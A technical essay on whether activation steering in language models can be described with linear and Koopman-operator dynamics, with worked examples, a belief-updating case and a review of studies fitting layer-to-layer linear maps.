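Multiplying the sum in brackets by I − A gives I − Aⁿ, because all the middle terms cancel. When every eigenvalue of A lies inside the unit circle, meaning that it is smaller than 1 in magnitude, Aⁿ shrinks to zero, and the difference settles at

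(I − A)⁻¹ u

In one dimension, if each step multiplies the existing shift by a factor of 0.5 and then adds a push of 0.5, the shift is 0.5 after the first push, then 0.75, then 0.875, and it approaches 1. A single push of 0.5 would fade to 0.25 and then 0.125. The same repeated push settles at 5 if the factor is 0.9, and at 50 if it is 0.99. With a factor of exactly 1, the shift grows by 0.5 per step without limit, and with a larger factor it grows exponentially. A strength that suits a ten-token answer could therefore be far too large for a thousand-token one if the factor is close to 1.

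Repeating a push also changes the direction of the shift. With the 2-by-2 matrix above, pushing by (0, 1) at every step leads to a settled shift of (10, 5). The first coordinate ends up moving twice as far as the second, even though every push is applied only to the second. Only a push along an eigenvector of A keeps its direction. An engineer who knows A can hold a shift s by pushing by (I − A)s at each step.

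### The same push in a system that needs a lift

The last section's two-variable system was

x₁ → 0.9 x₁

x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + x₁²

It becomes exactly linear once the list of observables includes x₁². Let x₂ be the behaviour of interest, and let the steering vector add α to x₁. The next value of x₂ changes by

(x₁ + α)² − x₁² = 2αx₁ + α²

With α = 0.5, this is +1.25 when x₁ = 1 and −0.75 when x₁ = −1. The same vector at the same strength pushes the behaviour in opposite directions, in a system with an exact Koopman model. Larger strengths give the following changes:

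| Strength α | Change in next x₂ when x₁ = 1 | Change in next x₂ when x₁ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | +8 | 0 |
| 3 | +15 | +3 |

In the right-hand column, the effect is first in the wrong direction, then zero, then in the intended direction. If half the contexts have x₁ = 1 and half have x₁ = −1, the average effect at α = 0.5 is +0.25. This would look like a small success in an evaluation that reports only averages, although the vector has the wrong effect in half the contexts.

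The lifted dynamics are still linear, so the propagation formula needs only one correction. With ψ for the list of observables, A for the lifted matrix and C for the matrix that recovers the state, the state changes after n steps by

C Aⁿ [ψ(h + αv) − ψ(h)]

The bracketed term is the edit in lifted coordinates. In the example it is (0.5, 0, x₁ + 0.25), so the same edit displaces the lifted state differently in different contexts. Three of the four predictions therefore fail: the effect depends on the context, it is not proportional to α, and the effects of separate edits do not add. For example, at x₁ = 1, two pushes of 0.5 together raise the next x₂ by 3, while their separate effects sum to 2.5.

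The prediction about rates still holds, because A is the same everywhere. At both x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, the effect on x₂ is 1.31 times as large after two steps as after one, and in the long run each step multiplies it by 0.81. In a larger system, contexts could differ in how strongly they excite each mode, but they would all share the same eigenvalues. So if a vector's effects vary in size and sign between prompts but fade at rates from one short list, that would favour a Koopman model over both a plain linear model and an arbitrary nonlinear one.

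One can also write the edit itself as a matrix. If the list includes the constant 1, adding α to x₁ gives

```
| x₁ + α    |   | 1    0   0   α  |   | x₁  |
| x₂        | = | 0    1   0   0  |   | x₂  |
| (x₁ + α)² |   | 2α   0   1   α² |   | x₁² |
| 1         |   | 0    0   0   1  |   | 1   |
```

In lifted coordinates, steering multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on α instead of adding a fixed vector. The tutorial *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that if the same finite list of functions is closed under the dynamics for every constant input u, the lifted state advances by a matrix A(u). According to *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), modeling the input's effect as a constant added term such as B u instead causes a systematic error that grows with the strength of the nonlinear coupling between input and state.

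A Koopman model of this kind would explain why a fixed vector fails on some inputs, but it would not justify steering with one. In the model, adding 0.5 to x₁ raises the next x₂ by 1.25 when x₁ = 1, but when x₁ = −1 the same increase comes from subtracting 0.5, so one has to observe the activation before choosing the edit.

### Which vectors would act the same way everywhere?

In the same nonlinear system, adding α to x₂ instead of x₁ changes x₂ by 0.5ⁿα after n steps, whatever the state, because the system never squares x₂.

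This is the general condition. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* gives the condition for the state after any number of steps to be a function of the starting state plus a fixed linear function of the inputs. Under technical conditions on the state space, some linear change of coordinates must split the state into two parts. One part responds linearly to the inputs and to its own current value. The other part contains all the nonlinearity, and the inputs never affect it.

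A one-step test cannot establish this. The paper's example is x → x² + u, where an input shifts the next state by exactly u in every context. After two steps, the state is

x⁴ + 2x²u₀ + u₀² + u₁

Setting u₀ = 0.5 shifts x by 0.5 at the first step, wherever x starts. At the second step, the shift is 1.25 if x started at 1 and 0.25 if it started at 0.

*Limitations of LTI Koopman Modeling for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Heeg and Worthmann, 2026) proves a related theorem for continuous time. The theorem assumes that the inputs can influence the state in every direction, directly or through the dynamics. Under that assumption, a lift that contains the state and has a constant input matrix B is exact only if the original system was already linear apart from a constant term, in which case the lift is unnecessary.

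They also fitted such models to a quadratic system with an input that acts on the squared coordinate, using 10,000 random samples and polynomial observables of increasing degree. After an initial rise, the error in predicting the system's own motion fell as the degree increased. But the error in predicting the effect of the input rose, because the same input changes higher powers more unevenly. So someone who adds observables until a model predicts ordinary text well may be making its predictions about steering edits worse.

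A transformer almost certainly fails the exact condition, because a vector added at a middle layer passes through the normalisation, attention and MLP of every later layer, none of which is linear. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* shows that when no exact model of the form A z + B u exists, no sequence of larger and larger lifts brings the error to zero. We would have to measure the remaining error to know whether it is small enough for the edits people want to make.

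### Linear representation is a separate claim

The linear representation hypothesis concerns activations at one place in the network, so it does not imply that their dynamics are linear. Nettasinghe and Joseph call it largely static. Lee and colleagues propose a testable version that sets an error tolerance for reading a concept and specifies an intervention that must change the output accordingly, but neither requirement constrains how the activation changes afterwards.

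A concept can be linear in the activation even when the dynamics are nonlinear. Suppose the activation is a single number h between 0 and 1, which is also the concept score and the output at that step, and each step maps h to 4h(1 − h). The score is linear in h, so adding 0.1 to h immediately raises the score by 0.1, whatever h is. But one step later, the same edit has raised the score by 0.2 if h was 0.2 (from 0.64 to 0.84) and lowered it by 0.2 if h was 0.7 (from 0.84 to 0.64).

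Even when the dynamics are linear, the concept can be a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose each step multiplies a two-dimensional activation by 0.9, and the concept is the activation's length. Since h and −h have the same length but opposite values of w · h, no linear function measures length in all directions. Adding a small steering vector that lengthens h would shorten −h. Lee and colleagues cite a similar case, in which recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric representations instead of along a direction.

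A steering vector shifts a concept score predictably when the score is a linear function of the activation and nearly a Koopman eigenfunction. The length in the last example is an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue 0.9, but not linear. In the two-variable system, x₂ is linear but not an eigenfunction, x₁² is an eigenfunction but not linear, and x₁ is both. Adding α to x₁ therefore shifts x₁ by 0.9ⁿα after n steps in every context, even though the system is nonlinear.

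For a score s(h) = w · h, suppose that each step gives

s(next) = λ s(h) + b + r(h)

where b is constant and the remainder r never exceeds ε in size, with or without steering. Subtracting the unsteered run from the steered one, as before, shows that a push αv changes the score after n steps by

λⁿ α w · v, with an error of at most 2ε (1 + |λ| + … + |λ|ⁿ⁻¹)

With λ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and an initial shift of 1, the predicted shift after ten steps is 0.35, with an error of at most 0.13. Under these conditions, a fixed vector is justified for this score without a model of the rest of the activation. However, λ can't be near zero, or the shift will disappear almost at once. The same approach would work for a few linear scores whose next values can be predicted from their current ones, with a small matrix in place of λ.

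This requirement is much weaker than linear dynamics for the whole activation. It has to be tested separately for each concept, because it might hold for politeness but not for refusal in the same model.

### Could any measurement refute the account?

Every deterministic system has a linear Koopman operator if you allow infinitely many observables, so the claim that activations are linear in some lift is always true. Even with finitely many observables, least squares can fit every snapshot pair exactly, whatever produced the data. This happens, for example, with 1,000 pairs and 1,000 observables that are linearly independent on those snapshots.

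*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines this problem in attempts to show that a network implements a given algorithm by mapping the algorithm's variables onto the network's activations. If the map can be any nonlinear function, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network. In the paper's experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. The learned maps also worked on unseen test data, so a good score on held-out text is not enough to show that a network implements the algorithm.

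Lee and colleagues find the common claim that some concepts are linearly represented similarly loose, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not being one of those concepts. Their remedy, fixing the terms of a claim before testing it, also works for a lift. Once ψ, A and C are fixed, the corrected propagation formula predicts the result of any edit with nothing left to adjust, and interventions left out of the fit can prove it wrong.

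Testing a lift requires interventions because two lifts can agree on all ordinary data and disagree about the effects of edits. In the two-variable system, trajectories that start with x₁ above zero stay there. On these trajectories, the observable x₁² equals x₁|x₁|, the square with the sign of x₁ attached. With either observable, the lift closes with the same matrix and predicts every held-out trajectory perfectly. But subtracting 3 from x₁ when it is 1 raises the next x₂ by 3 in the true system, while the model with x₁|x₁| predicts a fall of 5. Tests should therefore include interventions with new contexts, directions and strengths, and should run for as many steps as the steering has to last.

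A failed prediction refutes only the lift that made it, and a defender can always propose a larger one, which then has to face new interventions. Models of the form A z + B u are easier to refute. If C recovers the state from z, an input u changes a readout w after n steps by

w · C Aⁿ⁻¹ B u

The observables do not appear in this expression. If an edit reliably raises a linear readout in one context and lowers the same readout in another after the same number of steps, that result rules out every model of this form, however many observables it includes.

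A mistaken choice of state can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a prompt might fix a politeness level p, which the language model rereads from the attention cache at every generation step and uses to set its politeness score to p. Fitting the next score to the current one would then give a perfect eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, which predicts that a single push to the score lasts forever. In fact the push would vanish after one step, because the language model would reset the score to the cached p.

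## What is the state of a language model while it generates text?

The politeness model in the last example failed because its score was only part of the state. The fitted model left out the attention cache, which held the level that determined the next score. A state is any set of numbers that, together with the current input, determines the next state. If anything else about the past matters, two moments with the same recorded numbers can be followed by different numbers. No rule z(t+1) = F(z(t)), linear or not, can then be right for both.

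### The text so far, or the cache

A language model's weights stay fixed while it generates text, so the tokens so far determine the probability of each possible next token. The token history is therefore a state, and appending the sampled token gives the next state.

The attention cache is an equivalent state made of continuous numbers, as Pakniyat (2026) proves in a control-theoretic paper on decoder-only language models. The proof relies on the fact that a new token leaves every stored key and value unchanged. Let X(n) be all the keys and values of the first n tokens, and w the token that comes next. At each layer, the model computes one new key and value per head from w and the stored entries, and appends them to the cache. So

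X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w)

and the probabilities for the token after w also depend only on X(n) and w. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes generation in the same way, with the cache as the state and the sampled token as the input. The function φ is deterministic, and all the randomness is in the choice of w.

The cache is hard to use as the state of a linear model because it grows with each token. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores 0.33 megabytes per token, or roughly 160,000 numbers at two bytes each. After 1,000 tokens, the state has about 160 million numbers. A square matrix A acting on that state would need more than 10¹⁶ entries, and it would be too small once the next token was added.

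Software can limit the growth by dropping the oldest tokens. But if it leaves the remaining cache entries unchanged, they still contain information about the dropped tokens, as Krishnamurthy notes, so the remaining text no longer determines the state.

Steering also breaks the equivalence between text and cache, because the cache then depends on which vector was added and where, as well as on the tokens. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that when a difference-of-means vector is added at every position, no prompt can produce the same activations without steering, except in cases that have probability zero when the model's initial weights are random. A steered run and an unsteered run can therefore contain the same words and still continue differently. Predicting a steered run requires the edited cache, or the tokens and a full record of the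 edits.

### How much one activation leaves out

Researchers who model generation usually record something much smaller, such as one layer's activation at the latest token. Karnik and Bansal (2025) do this in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. They state that the exact state is the cache and that its growth makes it impractical for their purpose. In its place they use z(t), the activation of the last emitted token at layer 20. They also assume greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, and write

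z(t+1) = f(z(t) + u(t))

where u(t) is a steering edit. They call this model partially observable. From z(t), a trained network estimates whether the response will become offensive, and the method searches for an edit when the estimate falls below a safety threshold. Such a forecast can be useful even if f is only approximate, because it concerns one property of the response and not the whole next activation.

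In a run without edits, an exact f exists in principle. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations. The paper also compares the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and finds no two equal. The last activation therefore identifies the entire text, which determines everything the model will compute next.

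But a single real number can also encode a whole book in its decimals, and nobody could fit a useful linear model to that number. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the activations for the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. A linear model would have to recover old details of the text from differences like these. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the exact prompt, but it needs the activations at every position, and they leave recovery from the last position alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the activations at all positions.

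Even the guarantee in principle no longer holds once activations are edited. Suppose an engineer adds a vector that makes an activation in one text exactly equal to an activation in another. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the engineer keeps adding that vector, the activations at the next tokens almost surely differ again. The next activation also depends on the cache, which differs between the two texts, so the current activation is not the model's whole state.

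In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a tiny random vector, of length about 0.0004, to the embeddings of a prompt. They let a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continue from both the original and the changed version with greedy decoding, then compared the two runs' last-layer activations token by token. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the distance between the activations stayed small or shrank until the first token that differed. It then jumped and kept rising until it levelled off.

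To find out what carried the small difference forward, they restricted attention to the most recent w tokens:

| Attention window | What happened to the two runs |
|---|---|
| 1 token | They never diverged |
| A few tokens | They diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
| Large | They diverged after a delay |

With an intermediate window, the identical generated tokens soon filled it, and the model could no longer attend to the altered prompt. Any remaining difference in the generated tokens' activations was too small to change a later token. With a large window, the model could still attend to the prompt, and the runs diverged. This is good evidence that the latest activation leaves out information that later affects the text.

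Jaca and colleagues also report that distances between single activations fluctuate strongly, while distances between windows of several tokens change more smoothly. They conclude that the state is spread over the whole context. The conclusion is right, but this observation is weak evidence for it, because longer windows smooth almost any noisy series. They measured whole runs mainly in one small model, although they report a similar effect of window size in a second. The perturbations were also close to the 16-bit rounding error, which is about 0.0005 for typical activations, so rounding may have affected when a pair separated.

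### The sampled token as feedback

The jumps occur because the model reduces its last activation to a single token and feeds that token back as input. Suppose a model always picks the token with the higher score, and "good" scores 2.0 while "bad" scores 1.7. An edit at layer 13 that raises the score of "bad" to 1.9 doesn't change the choice. The next token's activations can differ only above layer 13, through the altered entries in the cache.

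An edit that raises the score by 0.4 changes the word to "bad". The next column then starts from a different embedding, so its activations differ from the first layer up. The size of this change depends on the two embeddings, not on the size of the edit. Doubling the edit from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore adds a new and much larger effect, so the response is not proportional to the strength. The restaurant review showed the same kind of threshold in a real model, changing from "very bland" to "very tasty" only at strength 1.5.

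Jaca and colleagues interpret the jumps as a sign of chaos, the exponential growth of small differences in a deterministic system. But the exponential curves they fitted generally described the distances poorly, because the distances grew in jumps. These jumps are a problem for a linear model whether or not they are a sign of chaos. Pakniyat also proves that greedy decoding with a limited context must eventually repeat itself, because only finitely many texts fit in the context. This doesn't make the text predictable, since the repetition might not start until long after any real response would have ended.

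### One text and the average over many

If the software samples tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one, the average effect of an edit has no threshold. If "good" and "bad" are the only options, the softmax gives "good" a probability of 57%. The smaller edit lowers this to 52% and the larger one to 48%. Each sampled text still contains one word or the other, but the share containing "good" falls smoothly as the edit gets stronger.

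The averages even obey an exact linear rule. Pakniyat treats every text that fits in the context window as one state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. If the row vector p(t) lists the probability of every possible text at step t, then

p(t+1) = p(t) P

where the matrix P contains the model's next-token probabilities. This rule is linear without any approximation. But GPT-2 small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible texts, and P needs a row for each. A practical linear model has to replace this list with a short one.

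The kind of prediction needed depends on the purpose. A developer who wants 90% of a chatbot's answers to be polite can work with averages, but a safety filter that has to stop one particular answer from becoming harmful requires a prediction about that answer.

### An exact case: updating a belief

A hidden Markov model is a simple random source of text for which both kinds of prediction can be worked out by hand. At each step, the source is in one of a few hidden states. It emits a token and moves to its next state, both with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the tokens can't know the hidden state, but can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The belief contains all the information from past tokens that helps predict the next one.

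Take two hidden states and two tokens, 0 and 1. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j:

```
T(0) = | 0.6   0.1 |      T(1) = | 0.2   0.1 |
       | 0.1   0.1 |             | 0.2   0.6 |
```

If b is the belief before token x, written as a row vector, the belief after it is bT(x) divided by the sum of its entries. For b = (0.5, 0.5) and token 0, bT(0) is (0.35, 0.10). Its sum, 0.45, is the probability of seeing that token, and dividing by it gives a belief of about (0.78, 0.22). From the same starting belief, bT(1) is (0.20, 0.35), so the belief after token 1 is about (0.36, 0.64).

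Each update is linear except for the division, which can be done once at the end. For example, the belief after a 0 and then a 1 is b T(0) T(1) divided by the sum of its entries. But the matrix depends on the token, so no single matrix describes how the belief changes in a particular text.

A single matrix does describe the average. Suppose the predictor writes its own text by sampling from its predictions, as a language model does. From (0.5, 0.5), the average next belief is

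0.45 × (0.78, 0.22) + 0.55 × (0.36, 0.64) = (0.55, 0.45)

The probabilities cancel the divisions, so the average is always b multiplied by T(0) + T(1). Least squares would find this matrix from enough data. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and it correctly predicts that the average belief approaches (0.6, 0.4), with the remaining distance halving at every step. In any one text, however, the belief keeps fluctuating. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the matrix predicts that the belief in the first state will be 0.55 after one step, but the actual value is always 0.78 or 0.36.

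Now let a steering edit move the belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3). This raises the probability of token 0 from 0.45 to 0.55. To compare the steered and unsteered runs, use the same random number to draw the token in both. One step later, the belief in the first state is as follows:

| Token drawn | Share of runs | Without the edit | With the edit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both | 45% | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
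| 1 without the edit, 0 with it | 10% | 0.36 | 0.82 | +0.45 |
| 1 in both | 45% | 0.36 | 0.44 | +0.08 |

The average shift is 0.10, half of the original 0.2, as the eigenvalue of 0.5 predicts. But no single run shifts by 0.10, and almost half of the average comes from the tenth of runs in which the token changed. An engineer who checked the linear model only against averages would find no error, even though the model mispredicts the shift in every run.

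In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs of this kind in real models. They gave six open models, with no further training, sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, written as strings of letters. After the models' predictions had stopped improving, linear probes could read the belief from single-token activations, with an R² at the best layer of 0.83 to 0.99 on held-out positions. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored far lower. In two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the activations also held more information about the belief than the next-token probabilities did. However, the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended on at most the one before, so part of the high R² has a less interesting explanation than belief tracking.

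They then edited the activations of the last few tokens to represent a different belief. This moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implies, but inserting random beliefs did not.

So one activation can contain the complete state of a simple source, even though it isn't a usable state for text in general. This gives some hope of finding a short list of quantities to model. But it doesn't show that the language model computes each belief from the previous one, because a transformer could recompute the belief from the cache at every step, as in the politeness example. Editing the belief at one token would then have little effect on the belief at the next. The edits to the last few tokens can't settle this, because Balcells and colleagues scored the predictions only at the final edited position. They also don't show whether belief information beyond the next token's probabilities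 affects later predictions.

### Modelling without the full cache

The simplest remedy is to use delay coordinates, which treat the last several activations as the state instead of only the latest. Jaca and colleagues compare language models to delay systems, whose next state depends on a stretch of the past, and measure distances over windows of 16 tokens. A window works well when old information fades. For example, after the two-state source emits three 1s in a row, the belief in the first state is 0.34 if the source was known to have started there and 0.31 if it was known to have started in the second state. In the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens.

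In ordinary text, a short window can leave out information that affects later tokens. An instruction at the start of a prompt can determine a word 500 tokens later, and a steering edit to the prompt stays in the cache long after it has left a 16-token window. A window also makes the state larger than a single activation. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16 activations contain 24,576 numbers, so one usually has to compress them before fitting a matrix. A modeller can check whether a window is long enough by adding older activations and measuring the one-step error on held-out texts. If the error falls, the shorter window was not a complete state.

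Some researchers fit their linear models to one sample per sentence instead of one per token, which reduces the noise from individual words. When Jaca and colleagues converted each sentence into one vector with a separate text encoder, the distance between two runs grew more gradually. These vectors can't be used directly for steering, because changing the encoder's output doesn't affect the language model. For steering, the state has to come from the language model's own activations. Sampling once per sentence also gives fewer data points, perhaps 50 from an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a controller that measures the state that rarely can't make corrections in the middle of a sentence.

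One can also treat the sampled tokens as known inputs, for example with

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B e(t)

where e(t) is the embedding of the token just sampled. This can greatly reduce the one-step error, because the model no longer has to guess the token. But a forecast of the next 50 steps needs 50 tokens that nobody has sampled yet. Steering also changes which tokens come up, so they are not independent inputs. If a modeller compares the steered and unsteered runs while holding the tokens fixed, the comparison includes only the effect through the cache. In the belief example, it would miss about 40% of the average effect.

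Adding a term for the token may not be enough, since each token in the belief example requires a different matrix. Fitting a separate matrix for each of 50,257 tokens would be impractical. A switching linear model instead uses a few matrices, one for each kind of passage, such as working through a calculation or stating an answer, and infers from the data which one applies at each step. Between switches, the formulas for propagating an edit hold with the current matrix. But an edit may also change when the next switch happens, and learning how requires runs that include edits.

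## How close to linear is the change from layer to layer?

The language model samples no tokens between two layers at the same token position. If we hold the attention cache of the earlier tokens fixed, the activation after one layer determines the activation after the next. A model of the change from layer to layer therefore avoids the two main difficulties of modelling generation, an incomplete state and randomly sampled tokens. It only has to approximate a known function, and researchers have measured in several ways how well a matrix can do that.

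### One matrix for every layer

The most demanding version uses the same matrix for the whole network. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted such matrices to seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they ran 100 prompts through each model, recorded one activation per prompt after every layer, and used DMD to fit a single matrix to all the transitions from one layer to the next. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 36 layers, so each of its matrices was fitted to 3,600 transitions between activations of 2,048 numbers.

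They then predicted each activation from the true activation one layer below and measured the length of the error relative to the length of the activation. This relative error averaged 0.184. They converted errors to R² with the formula R² = 1 − error², and the result varied greatly with depth:

| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | R² |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 0.35 |
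| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 0.48 |
| Between layers 3 and 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to layer 36 | 0.73 |

The other six models had a similar profile, and the median over layers was at least 0.987 in all seven. Kayal and Dashti also cite a similar result from 2024 by Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found that the activations of adjacent layers matched almost perfectly after the best linear alignment, especially in the middle of the network.

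An R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence for linear models here than it would usually be, because this version of R² compares the fit with predicting a vector of zeros instead of the average activation. (The −0.04 at the first transition means that zeros would have been slightly more accurate than the matrix.) Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the next activation usually resembles the current one, and almost any sensible prediction beats zeros.

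The identity baseline, which predicts no change from one layer to the next, measures how much of the accuracy is carry-over. On five of the subjects, its relative error was 0.245, and the fitted matrix reduced this by 22%, to 0.190. By the same formula, these errors correspond to R² values of about 0.94 and 0.96. Kayal and Dashti do not report the baseline for each layer, so the R² of 0.99 in the interior layers could be almost entirely carry-over. The four transitions with the lowest R² account for nearly half of the total error, and much of the 22% improvement may come from them.

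These are also errors for a single step. If each of 30 layers added a 10% error in an unrelated direction, and later layers passed these errors on unchanged, a rollout through all 30 would be off by about 55%.

Kayal and Dashti interpret the poor fit at the two ends of the network as nonlinearity. A poor fit can't establish that, because a matrix shared across layers also fits badly wherever a linear layer differs from the others. If 35 layers left the activation unchanged and one doubled it, all 36 would be linear, but a single matrix fitted to them would be close to the identity and would miss about half of the doubled activation.

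Real layers differ in this way. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) used a lifted state to compare a single matrix shared across layers with a separate matrix for each layer in three models. Fitting each layer separately reduced the relative error on held-out transitions from 0.433 to 0.263 in GPT-2 small, from 0.417 to 0.326 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.291 to 0.244 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The eigenvalues of adjacent layers' matrices also differed by much more than sampling noise could explain.

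Another weakness of the shared matrices as models of steering is that each has rank 100, so it maps any push orthogonal to a certain 100-dimensional subspace to zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, such pushes span 1,948 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the matrix predicts that a steering vector in one of those directions would vanish after one layer. In the real network, the residual stream carries the push forward, along with any change it causes in the layer's output. Kayal and Dashti made no interventions, so their scores could not reveal this.

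Kayal and Dashti fitted the matrices mainly to compare subjects. They split each subject's prompts in two, fitted a matrix to each half, and compared the 50 modes that contributed most to the activations. For 97% of subjects, the closest match for one half was the other half of the same subject. This suggests that the best matrix depends on the topic, which would be a problem for a steering method that uses one matrix for all text. But the modes also depend on where a subject's activations lie, and they did not check whether the main directions of the activations alone would identify subjects equally well.

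### Predicting the step instead of the state

Predicting the step, h_next − h, instead of the next activation removes carry-over from the score. On Kayal and Dashti's five subjects, the identity baseline had a squared error of about 6% of the activation's squared length, and the fitted matrix had 3.6%. The same fit therefore explains about 96% of the activation but only 40% of the step.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, measured how activations change from layer to layer in two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In the main experiment, Quemy took each token in the vocabulary, such as "dog", and averaged the activations at all positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where that token came next. Repeating this at every layer gave one average path through the network per token, or 25,268 paths in the smaller model. Quemy then reduced each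 average to 16 principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most, and fitted two rules to each transition between layers. The first was an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and the second also included the squares and pairwise products of the 16 components.

The quadratic rule predicted the steps of held-out tokens better than the affine rule at all 12 transitions of the smaller model and all 24 of the larger. In the smaller model, its median R² was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the affine rule. This seems to support lifting, since squares and products are extra observables.

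Quemy's control experiment undermines that reading. It replaced the real steps with artificial ones that were affine, apart from noise, in all 768 dimensions. After reduction to 16 components, the quadratic rule still performed better at all 12 transitions, with nearly 90% of its original margin.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every activation (x, y) lies on the curve y = x², and that a layer changes x to x + y, which is linear in x and y. To someone who records only x, the layer looks nonlinear, because x changes to x + x². Dropping the observable y makes the linear rule nonlinear, the reverse of a Koopman lift. When Quemy repeated the control with activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which has no such curves, the quadratic rule did not outperform the linear one at any transition. Most of the apparent nonlinearity therefore came from the shape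 of the data.

Some nonlinearity remained at full width. Quemy trained a neural network to predict the affine map's error, and corrected for how much of a planted nonlinear term the network could detect. About 3% of the step was nonlinear for the average paths. For 64,000 individual activations, the median over layers was 17%, ranging from 2% to 25%. Averaging over contexts removes much of a layer's response to any particular context. Since steering changes individual activations, 17% is the more relevant figure, although it comes from a single small model.

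This figure is compatible with an R² of 0.99. If the squared length of the step is 6% of the activation's, and 17% of the step is nonlinear, the nonlinear part is about 1% of the whole activation, which would barely show on Kayal and Dashti's scale. The difference between the two papers is mostly in what counts as a large error.

At full width, a separate affine map for each transition explained 45% to 92% of the variation in individual steps. That range includes the first transition, so the −0.04 in Qwen2.5-3B may be largely due to the first layer differing from the rest. The quadratic rule had its largest advantage at the last transition, which in Quemy's data includes the network's final normalisation. If Kayal and Dashti also recorded the last activation after that normalisation, the normalisation would account for some of their drop to 0.73.

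Much of the step from one layer to the next is irrelevant to steering. In Quemy's averages, a shift common to all tokens typically made up 76% of the squared step. The constant in an affine map captures this shift easily, but the shift cancels when one subtracts an unsteered run from a steered one.

Quemy also tested rollouts, using a nonlinear rule that predicts each step from the steps of similar tokens. The rollouts started at the bottom of the network, and each step was the average predicted by the rule plus a randomly drawn error. By the middle of the network, the simulated activations had only 53% of the spread of the real ones. When each simulated token instead received the successive errors of one real token, the spread stayed between 93% and 119% of the real spread up to the final transition. A token's errors are therefore related from one layer to the next, which an average of one-step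 errors cannot show.

### Do extra observables help?

Kayal and Dashti tested one kind of lift, kernel DMD with a Gaussian kernel. The kernel measures the similarity of two activations x and x′ as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The best of ten settings had a relative error of 0.64, compared with 0.190 for the plain matrix, so they dropped the lift.

This was a sensible choice for their purpose, but it is weak evidence against lifting in general. If the observables include the original coordinates, least squares can give all the others zero weight, so the lifted model fits its training data at least as well as the plain matrix and can only do worse on new data. A Gaussian kernel's observables do not include the coordinates. Each is a bump centred on one recorded activation, so the fit has to combine thousands of bumps even to represent no change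 between layers. This is very hard with a few thousand activations scattered through 2,048 dimensions. Six of the ten settings had errors above 1, worse than predicting zeros, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. Polynomial or learned observables might still work.

*Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (2025) trains one network to translate the activations of another into coordinates that change linearly from layer to layer, and to translate them back. The paper tests this on classifiers of handwritten digits and of points in a yin-yang pattern, and edits the linear rule to make the model of the classifier forget a chosen class. Editing is the right kind of test for a model meant to guide steering. But a digit classifier has only ten possible outputs and no attention cache, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work on a language model.

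Dhor and Chen used a fixed list that combines principal directions with random Fourier features, which are cosines of randomly chosen projections of the activation. They treat the attention output at each layer as an outside input u and fit

ψ(h_next) ≈ A ψ(h) + B u

separately for each layer. With 32 observables, the relative error was 0.30 in GPT-2 small, 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.15 in Qwen3-8B-Base. These errors concern the lifted coordinates, so one can't compare them directly with Kayal and Dashti's.

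### Can two researchers find the same eigenvalues?

Researchers who train separate sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into interpretable features, often get different features from the same model. Dhor and Chen wanted a description that depends less on the method. They prove that the eigenvalues of A are identifiable, meaning that enough data will recover them whatever texts one samples. With N observables and M samples, the largest error in any eigenvalue is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

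√((N + log(1/δ)) / M)

Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. The main assumptions are:

- The observables close exactly, for every attention output.
- The attention outputs vary in every direction and are uncorrelated with the observables.
- Extreme values of the observables and attention outputs are rare.
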